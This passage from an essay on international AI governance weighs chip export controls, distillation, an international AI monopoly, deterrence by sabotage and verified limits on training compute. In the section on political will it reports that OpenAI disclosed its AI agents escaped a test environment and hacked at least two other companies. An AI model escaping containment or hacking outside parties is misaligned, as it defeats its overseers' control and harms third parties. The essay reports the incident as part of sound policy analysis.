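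But Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies, without China. The NPT, on which he models his agreement, included the Soviet Union. In her review of 43 works on the nuclear analogy, Hatz reports the view of Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. A regime aimed at the second-strongest AI power resembles CoCom more than the NPT. It also lacks NPT+'s appeal to great powers, since NPT+ requires none of them to give anything up.

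### Has denial worked?

By late 2026 the chip controls had been in force for four years, and models close to the frontier were free to download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Amazon can buy all the restricted chips it wants, so the lag does not depend only on access to chips, though a company may also choose not to release its best model openly.

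One way to keep up is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) reports that a review of more than 300 Chinese documents shows developers using American models in increasingly sophisticated ways, which helps to offset the chip controls. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that the Chinese armed forces also use distillation, based on a review of more than 80 papers and patents.

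Distillation is a bigger problem for NPT+ than for the export controls. NPT+ would compensate the have-nots with API access to models, which is also what a developer needs to distil a model. Suppliers can limit and monitor how customers use this access, but the more generous the compensation, the more of the technology leaks.

Smuggling weakens denial more directly. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025 and has since been broken up by the US Department of Justice. By Belfield's estimates, that sum would buy a small version of the cluster needed for a GPT-4-generation model, but the next generation needs a cluster costing $1 billion to $10 billion. A single network could not equip a frontier laboratory, although several undetected ones might. In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing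 that he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*.

This doesn't prove that the controls failed, because nobody knows how long the lag would have been without them. The controls may also limit how much AI China can run more than how good that AI is. According to figures from the research group Epoch AI, which Gomes cites, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance in 2025 and China had about 15 percent. A country with five times the computing power can run about five times as many copies of an equally good model, which matters a great deal in a contest between economies or armies but much less if the fear is that a small group will use one copy to design a pathogen. A three-month lag gives governments about three months to prepare for that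 danger.

### An international monopoly

If it is too dangerous for several states to possess a technology, one international body could hold it for all of them. The idea dates from the start of the nuclear age. The physicist Niels Bohr urged President Roosevelt to share atomic knowledge with the Soviet Union in the hope of an "open world" without secrets. In 1946, a group of American officials and experts produced the more guarded Acheson–Lilienthal report. It concluded that inspection alone offered no prospect of security between rival nations, partly because inspectors would argue endlessly over which nuclear work was peaceful. It proposed that an international authority control all uranium and thorium, starting with the mines.

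Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the United Nations later that year. Hatz attributes its failure to rising Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. The Soviet Union also saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. That suspicion was understandable, since the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. An AI monopoly set up while one country is ahead would raise the same suspicion.

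Emery-Xu and colleagues propose chips as the modern counterpart of uranium. The international body would control the supply of advanced chips and might keep its training methods secret. Many others could still write code and analyse data, as long as nobody could build transformative AI without the body's help. The comparison weakens over time because algorithms improve. They note that in computer vision, better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every six months. At that rate, a model that needs 1,000 chips today would need about one five years from now. The body could stay ahead by building ever larger systems, but it would have to control increasingly ordinary hardware to stop others from building systems of a given level of danger.

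The main advantage Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager claim for a monopoly is lighter monitoring. Under a cap on development, states keep their data centres and inspectors have to find out what is running in them, whereas under a monopoly inspectors only need to check that no one else has a large data centre. But countries also need large data centres to use AI, and if they keep them, inspectors still have to tell permitted work from forbidden work. A monopoly therefore makes monitoring much lighter only if the international body also runs most of the world's advanced AI, which would make it far more powerful.

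A large enough lead might make even this unnecessary. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that if the United States and the European Union pooled their resources, they might get so far ahead that others would give up trying to catch them. Belfield also favours a joint project of the United States and its allies, but thinks espionage and AI's military value make one with China neither feasible nor desirable. An allied project would give one bloc a monopoly, and China would have at least as much reason to object as the Soviet Union had in 1946. A lead would also not protect against weaker systems that are already dangerous. If modest AI could help make a bioweapon, the world would need global inspections however far ahead the bloc was.

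### Guarding against the monopolist

The body might seize power for itself, or a group of states might capture it and shut the others out. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect countries of the Global South to be especially wary, but hope the body would lack the physical means to dominate anyone, much as a scientific agency with a warhead but no missile could not attack a state. That is less comforting for AI, which could do great damage through computer networks alone.

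One safeguard would be to make large training runs impossible unless every major power supplied a digital key. The United States and China might each accept the other's veto over a third party more readily than over their own systems. But the keys would not control what the body does with a model after training. Building the keys jointly would also require trust. Hatz describes Ding's study of American cooperation on nuclear safety, which found that sharing the more complex technologies required close technical work and exposed sensitive information.

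The other, simpler safeguard is to put the computers where any major power could destroy them. Taiwan already serves a similar purpose by accident, because it makes a very large share of the world's advanced chips and is highly vulnerable to attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues apply similar reasoning to national projects. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that seeks AI dominance can expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals might start with espionage and covert sabotage of training runs, move on to open cyberattacks on cooling or power, and in the extreme case bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this is already the strategic situation and needs no treaty, but they recommend building data centres far from cities, agreeing not to fortify them and making clear which projects would provoke an attack, so that ordinary consumer services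 are safe.

Both ideas draw on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers limited their missile defences and so stayed vulnerable to each other. They differ in whose property is exposed. States would have agreed in advance to leave the monopoly's site open to attack, and it could stand on neutral ground, whereas a strike on a data centre inside the United States or China could start a war between nuclear powers. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller adds that the victim of a covert attack may not know whom to punish, and that leaders may act on mistaken beliefs about a rival's AI. Neither arrangement helps once someone has copied the model and moved it elsewhere.

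### Hegemony without a plan

One actor could also gain sole control without anyone planning it. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that once a company has paid to train a model, each use may cost it as little as a few cents. The company with the most customers can therefore spread its training costs most widely and pay for the next model. It may also use its AI to speed up its own research, hold data that rivals cannot afford and build its models into software that people already use. If these advantages reinforce one another, its lead widens until competitors drop out. That could make the world safer in one respect, because a company far ahead has less reason to cut corners on safety, but everyone else would depend on its goodwill.

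Scholars disagree about whether such a lead would amount to political dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that advanced AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers or make missile defence work, leaving rivals unable to deter the leader with nuclear weapons. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, considers this very unlikely. He argues that the attacker could never test such a first strike under real conditions, and that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or disconnect them from networks. If Fearon is right, even a country with a huge AI-driven economy could not safely invade a nuclear power.

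So far the lead does not seem to be widening. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. Ergo's 175-day lag is the longest he lists, but the Chinese model had already done better. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the average lag at about four months. It also finds that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models, so on those figures open models are catching up.

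This is only weak evidence against the expectation that leads will widen. The figures compare open models with closed ones, not China with the United States, and laboratories may have stronger models that they have not released. Emery-Xu and colleagues also knew that rivals could copy most advances within months, and predicted that this might change only when AI began to generate insights that build on one another. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how that might happen if AI systems did all the research themselves, which might compress a decade of progress into a year. At ten times today's pace, a 93-day lead would amount to about two and a half years of present-day progress until rivals sped up too.

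Distillation makes it harder to predict how the gap between the leader and its rivals will change. A leader needs many customers to pay for its next model, but rivals can also buy access and train their own models on the outputs. If a company or government decided that the most capable systems were too valuable to sell, rivals would lose this way of catching up, and the gap could grow even if the underlying economics stayed the same.

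## Verified limits on AI development

Verifiable limits on AI development would bind even the holders of advanced AI, who can still race one another if the only restriction is on who holds it. Emery-Xu and colleagues divide this option by who enforces the limits. Under technology caps, states enforce an agreed limit themselves, through domestic law, export controls and retaliation against countries that ignore it. An outside body may monitor compliance but cannot enforce it. International verification gives such a body some control over development, for example by making large training runs impossible without its permission.

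Both versions would address dangers that remain under non-proliferation. If building advanced AI is itself hazardous, having fewer builders lowers the risk without removing it. If finished models spread too easily for any club of states to contain, the best time to intervene is before anyone trains them.

### Five tests

A verification regime has to detect a violation early enough for other states to stop it from shifting the balance of power. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that any proposal must consider how long a violation would take to discover, how long the violator would need to gain a significant advantage (the breakout time), and whether other states could disrupt the project in time. They say it must also consider what position each major power would be in if the regime collapsed, and how the world would move from the current situation to the proposed regime.

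The first three tests work together. Suppose inspectors need three months to notice a forbidden training run, and governments need two more to stop it. The regime works if breakout takes eight months but fails if it takes four, even when inspectors are certain to find the violation eventually.

The other two tests explain why a state might refuse a limit that it expects everyone to obey. If it gave up data centres and its rival did not, the agreement's collapse would leave it worse off than if it had never signed. A state that is ahead also gives up more by signing, so Emery-Xu and colleagues think limits are easiest to agree on before any state has a large lead or capabilities to hide. A state's leaders may also overrate its lead. President Truman insisted that the Soviet Union would never build an atomic bomb, although Robert Oppenheimer argued that it soon would.

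Simple rules do better on these tests than subtle ones. Inspectors enforcing rules on permitted uses must find out what each computation is for, and the parties will argue over unclear cases, which is partly why the Acheson–Lilienthal report rejected inspection. A ceiling on computing power is easier to enforce because inspectors only need to know how much a state is using. But a ceiling also blocks harmless large models and permits dangerous small ones.

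Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that caps could make a race worse. By holding the leaders back, a cap might leave many competitors close together on the verge of a major advance, which would raise the chance that one of them cheats or abandons its precautions. This risk is uncertain because the formal models disagree about whether parity is dangerous. It also depends on how firm the cap is. Nobody can win by rushing past a cap while it holds, but the race becomes dangerous if states expect the cap to fail and prepare to be first when it does.

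### Have great powers ever accepted such limits?

In the 2024 paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues object mainly that they know of no clear case in which great powers limited the development of an important weapon without having a military substitute for it. They list arms control agreements since 1868 in an appendix and say that none is a precedent for verified limits on the major powers.

The great powers gave up little by signing the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which looks like a counterexample because it bans development as well as production and stockpiling. Biological weapons could harm the attacker's own side, and British analysts thought they would add almost nothing to the deterrent effect of the hydrogen bomb. The ban also denied poorer states a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The signatories thought verification was impossible but signed anyway, because violations would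 not have been a critical threat to them. The Soviet Union later violated the convention flagrantly.

The authors correctly say in the main text that this convention has no verification provisions, but in the appendix they list "national technical means" for it, which are satellites and other equipment that a state uses to watch another from outside. The appendix also lists only national technical means for START I and New START, although both treaties provided for on-site inspections. Omitting the inspections matters more, because the authors argue that major powers have refused invasive monitoring.

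Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager discount the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 because it banned deploying nuclear weapons in space, not developing them, and because the superpowers had largely lost interest in such weapons. They add that verification is simple because space is transparent. This is only partly true, since a state can track a satellite from the ground but cannot easily tell whether it carries a warhead.

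They read the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 in the same way: it limited the deployment of defences that would not have worked well anyway, and the United States abandoned it once the technology looked viable. But the treaty also restricted development, as American negotiators defined it. Article V banned developing and testing sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based systems. The negotiators took "development" to begin with field testing, which satellites could observe, so laboratory research remained legal.

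The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is harder to reconcile with the historical claim made by Emery-Xu and colleagues. It bans the development of chemical weapons, and the United States, Russia and China all accept international inspections under it. They themselves classify the convention as a precedent for International Verification and describe its verification regime as intrusive. They can defend their claim only by arguing that chemical weapons had substitutes. That is plausible, since nuclear and precise conventional weapons had made gas largely unnecessary for a great power. Compliance has also been imperfect. Britain blamed Russia for using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018.

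The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is good evidence that great powers will admit inspectors to military sites. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each stationed inspectors at the gates of a missile plant in the other's country. However, the treaty banned production and flight tests but not research, and both sides kept other missiles that could hit many of the same targets. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile.

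The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the hardest case for the claim about substitutes. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy capped their fleets of battleships, then the main measure of naval power, and limited new ones to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. This restricted what engineers could develop, and no other ship could fully replace a battleship at the time, though navies turned to cruisers, aircraft and submarines for some of the same work. The treaty had no verification provisions, but battleships took years to build and were hard to hide. Its limits lasted until the end of 1936, after Japan had given notice that it would leave.

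The historical claim therefore depends heavily on what "development" and "substitute" mean. Hardly any treaty could count as a precedent if "development" means only laboratory research, and none could if any other means of defence counts as a "substitute", because a state that gives up one weapon always has others. A more modest claim fits the record better, namely that great powers have accepted strict limits when they believed they would be secure without the weapon. If nuclear deterrence survives advanced AI, as James Fearon expects, nuclear weapons might provide that security. But they could not replace the economic growth a state would give up by limiting AI.

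### Could anyone check?

Since 2024, the technical prospects for verification have become clearer. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examined which agreements states could verify under four pessimistic assumptions. These were that developers could train large models across many data centres with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms would quickly reduce the computing power needed, that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that treaties might have to govern even that work in detail. Trager also co-wrote the 2024 paper.

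| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks, or AI chips | Yes, if the sender tolerates the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

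Harack and colleagues propose that states install simple verification devices in one another's data centres, for instance in the networking equipment. These devices would produce cryptographic commitments, short strings of characters that don't reveal the data but can show later whether it has been changed. The states would also build a neutral data centre that all of them could inspect and none could secretly control. When a state had to prove that it had followed the rules, it would send the underlying data there in encrypted form. The neutral computers would confirm that the data matched the earlier commitment, test it against the rules and release only the result.

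In this way, a government could show that a training run was legal without handing over the model. This would weaken the 2024 paper's argument for crude ceilings, because automated tests could distinguish permitted from forbidden computations without inspectors reading the data. It would also address the authors' worry that a verification system open enough for a rival to trust could help the rival interfere with it. However, Harack and colleagues call for more research on resisting very sophisticated attacks.

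The scheme does less to meet the political tests. States would have to let rivals inspect and continuously monitor hardware in all relevant data centres, including those that do secret work. They would still need their own intelligence to check for undeclared sites, and if they proved a violation, they would still have to work out how to stop it. Harack and colleagues say that without political will, AI computations will remain largely unverifiable.

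Their five-year estimate also depends on which hardware states use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement and finds that those most needed for treaties, such as a meter inside each chip that counts its operations, are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that widespread deployment would take another four years. The total is five and a half to eight years. Harack and colleagues expect separate devices outside the chip to take much less time, perhaps months, but they admit that the cost and difficulty of using them at scale are unknown.

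Some cruder tools already work. Cloud companies keep records of the chips their customers use, and power meters can reveal large computing sites. Software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative settings. Even so, if it wrongly flagged 5 percent of lawful jobs, inspectors would have to investigate 500 false alarms for every 10,000 lawful jobs. Ansari suggests following the example of nuclear inspectors and aiming for hardware that reveals tampering rather than hardware that makes it impossible.

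### A draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written by a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, and would have to approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would cover new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and was already free to download.

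Members would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in monitored facilities. Outside those facilities, 16 H100s would need about four years to reach the banned level if each sustained 500 trillion operations a second.

A fixed ceiling on computing power becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run at the limit in five years would achieve what takes 243 times as much computing power today. They therefore also want to restrict research into better algorithms, and to verify this through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They think this is practical because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. It would still be far more intrusive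 than counting chips, and it would test scientists' willingness to accept limits on their own work much more severely than Asilomar did.

The draft meets some of the five tests better than others. Chip tracking and inspections should help with early discovery, and members could respond to a violation with sanctions or, if necessary, by disrupting the project. But breakout could be quick because the chips would still exist. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the chips and the factories that make them might extend the time to breakout to a decade or more, but they chose to preserve the safe use of existing AI. If the agreement collapsed, the states with the most chips could resume first. The United States would also give up its lead. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency measures and building up to the full treaty in stages, and they concede that the political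 will for it does not yet exist.

### Political will in 2026

Support for preparing such limits has since grown inside the AI companies. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that the industry might have to pace AI development. A week after the disclosure, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter did not ask for a slowdown itself. Willison (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories.

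The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, finds some evidence that companies are close to automating AI research but says the likely acceleration and its risks are poorly understood. It recommends setting thresholds for automated research in advance. If one were crossed, companies would have incentives to move staff and chips to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. IFP warns that without better verification, governments would have to rely on blunt measures such as shutting data centres, so "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on verifying the use of AI computing power. IFP wants the American government and industry to build a fully verifiable data centre and pay teams to try to cheat on mock agreements.

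Governments have so far agreed to much less than verified limits. In September the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Lawder and Chiacu (2026) reported his statement for Reuters in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement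 would work.

This understanding is closer to the norms of use in NPT+ than to a verified limit. It does not restrict development, and it concerns military systems, which Harack and colleagues expect to remain difficult to verify even after years of effort. Both leaders could make the promise without giving up a capability or accepting inspections.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The independent checks could give governments practice in verification, but the proposal would not cap development.

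### Would limits favour China?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that the United States should not want such an agreement. They expect American courts and agencies to enforce a treaty at home while the Chinese Communist Party ignores it. They also argue that China is behind in advanced models and chips, and would gain by slowing others down while it tried to speed up. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements as evidence that democracies keep their promises and often fail to respond when adversaries break theirs.

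They also think that verification cannot work because AI is a general-purpose technology. The same model can write a legal brief or help with a phishing campaign, and switching between the two changes no inventory that inspectors could check. They want the United States to move as fast as possible and use its control of chips and chipmaking tools to deny AI to its adversaries.

Advocates of verification answer the charge of cheating by arguing that a treaty with good verification does not rely on the other side's courts or goodwill. IFP points out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear weapons without trusting each other. The INF Treaty supports both sides of this argument. Inspectors confirmed that the Soviet Union had destroyed its missiles, but the United States later accused Russia of violating the treaty, and the accusations led to its end rather than to renewed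 compliance.

The claim that inspectors would have nothing to count is weaker. Dodge and Hochberg are right that an inventory cannot show how a model is used, but chips are physical objects that inspectors could count, and a limit on training would apply whatever the model is for. Their own policy of denial also requires the United States to know where chips go and who uses them, and much of that tracking would help to verify a treaty.

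Their point about the leader's interests is harder to answer. IFP wants the United States to extend its lead while preparing for cooperation, because a larger lead would give it more leverage in negotiations and more time to manage risks. But it would also have more to lose from a cap. A leading state would have reason to sign only if it feared the consequences of racing more than it valued winning.
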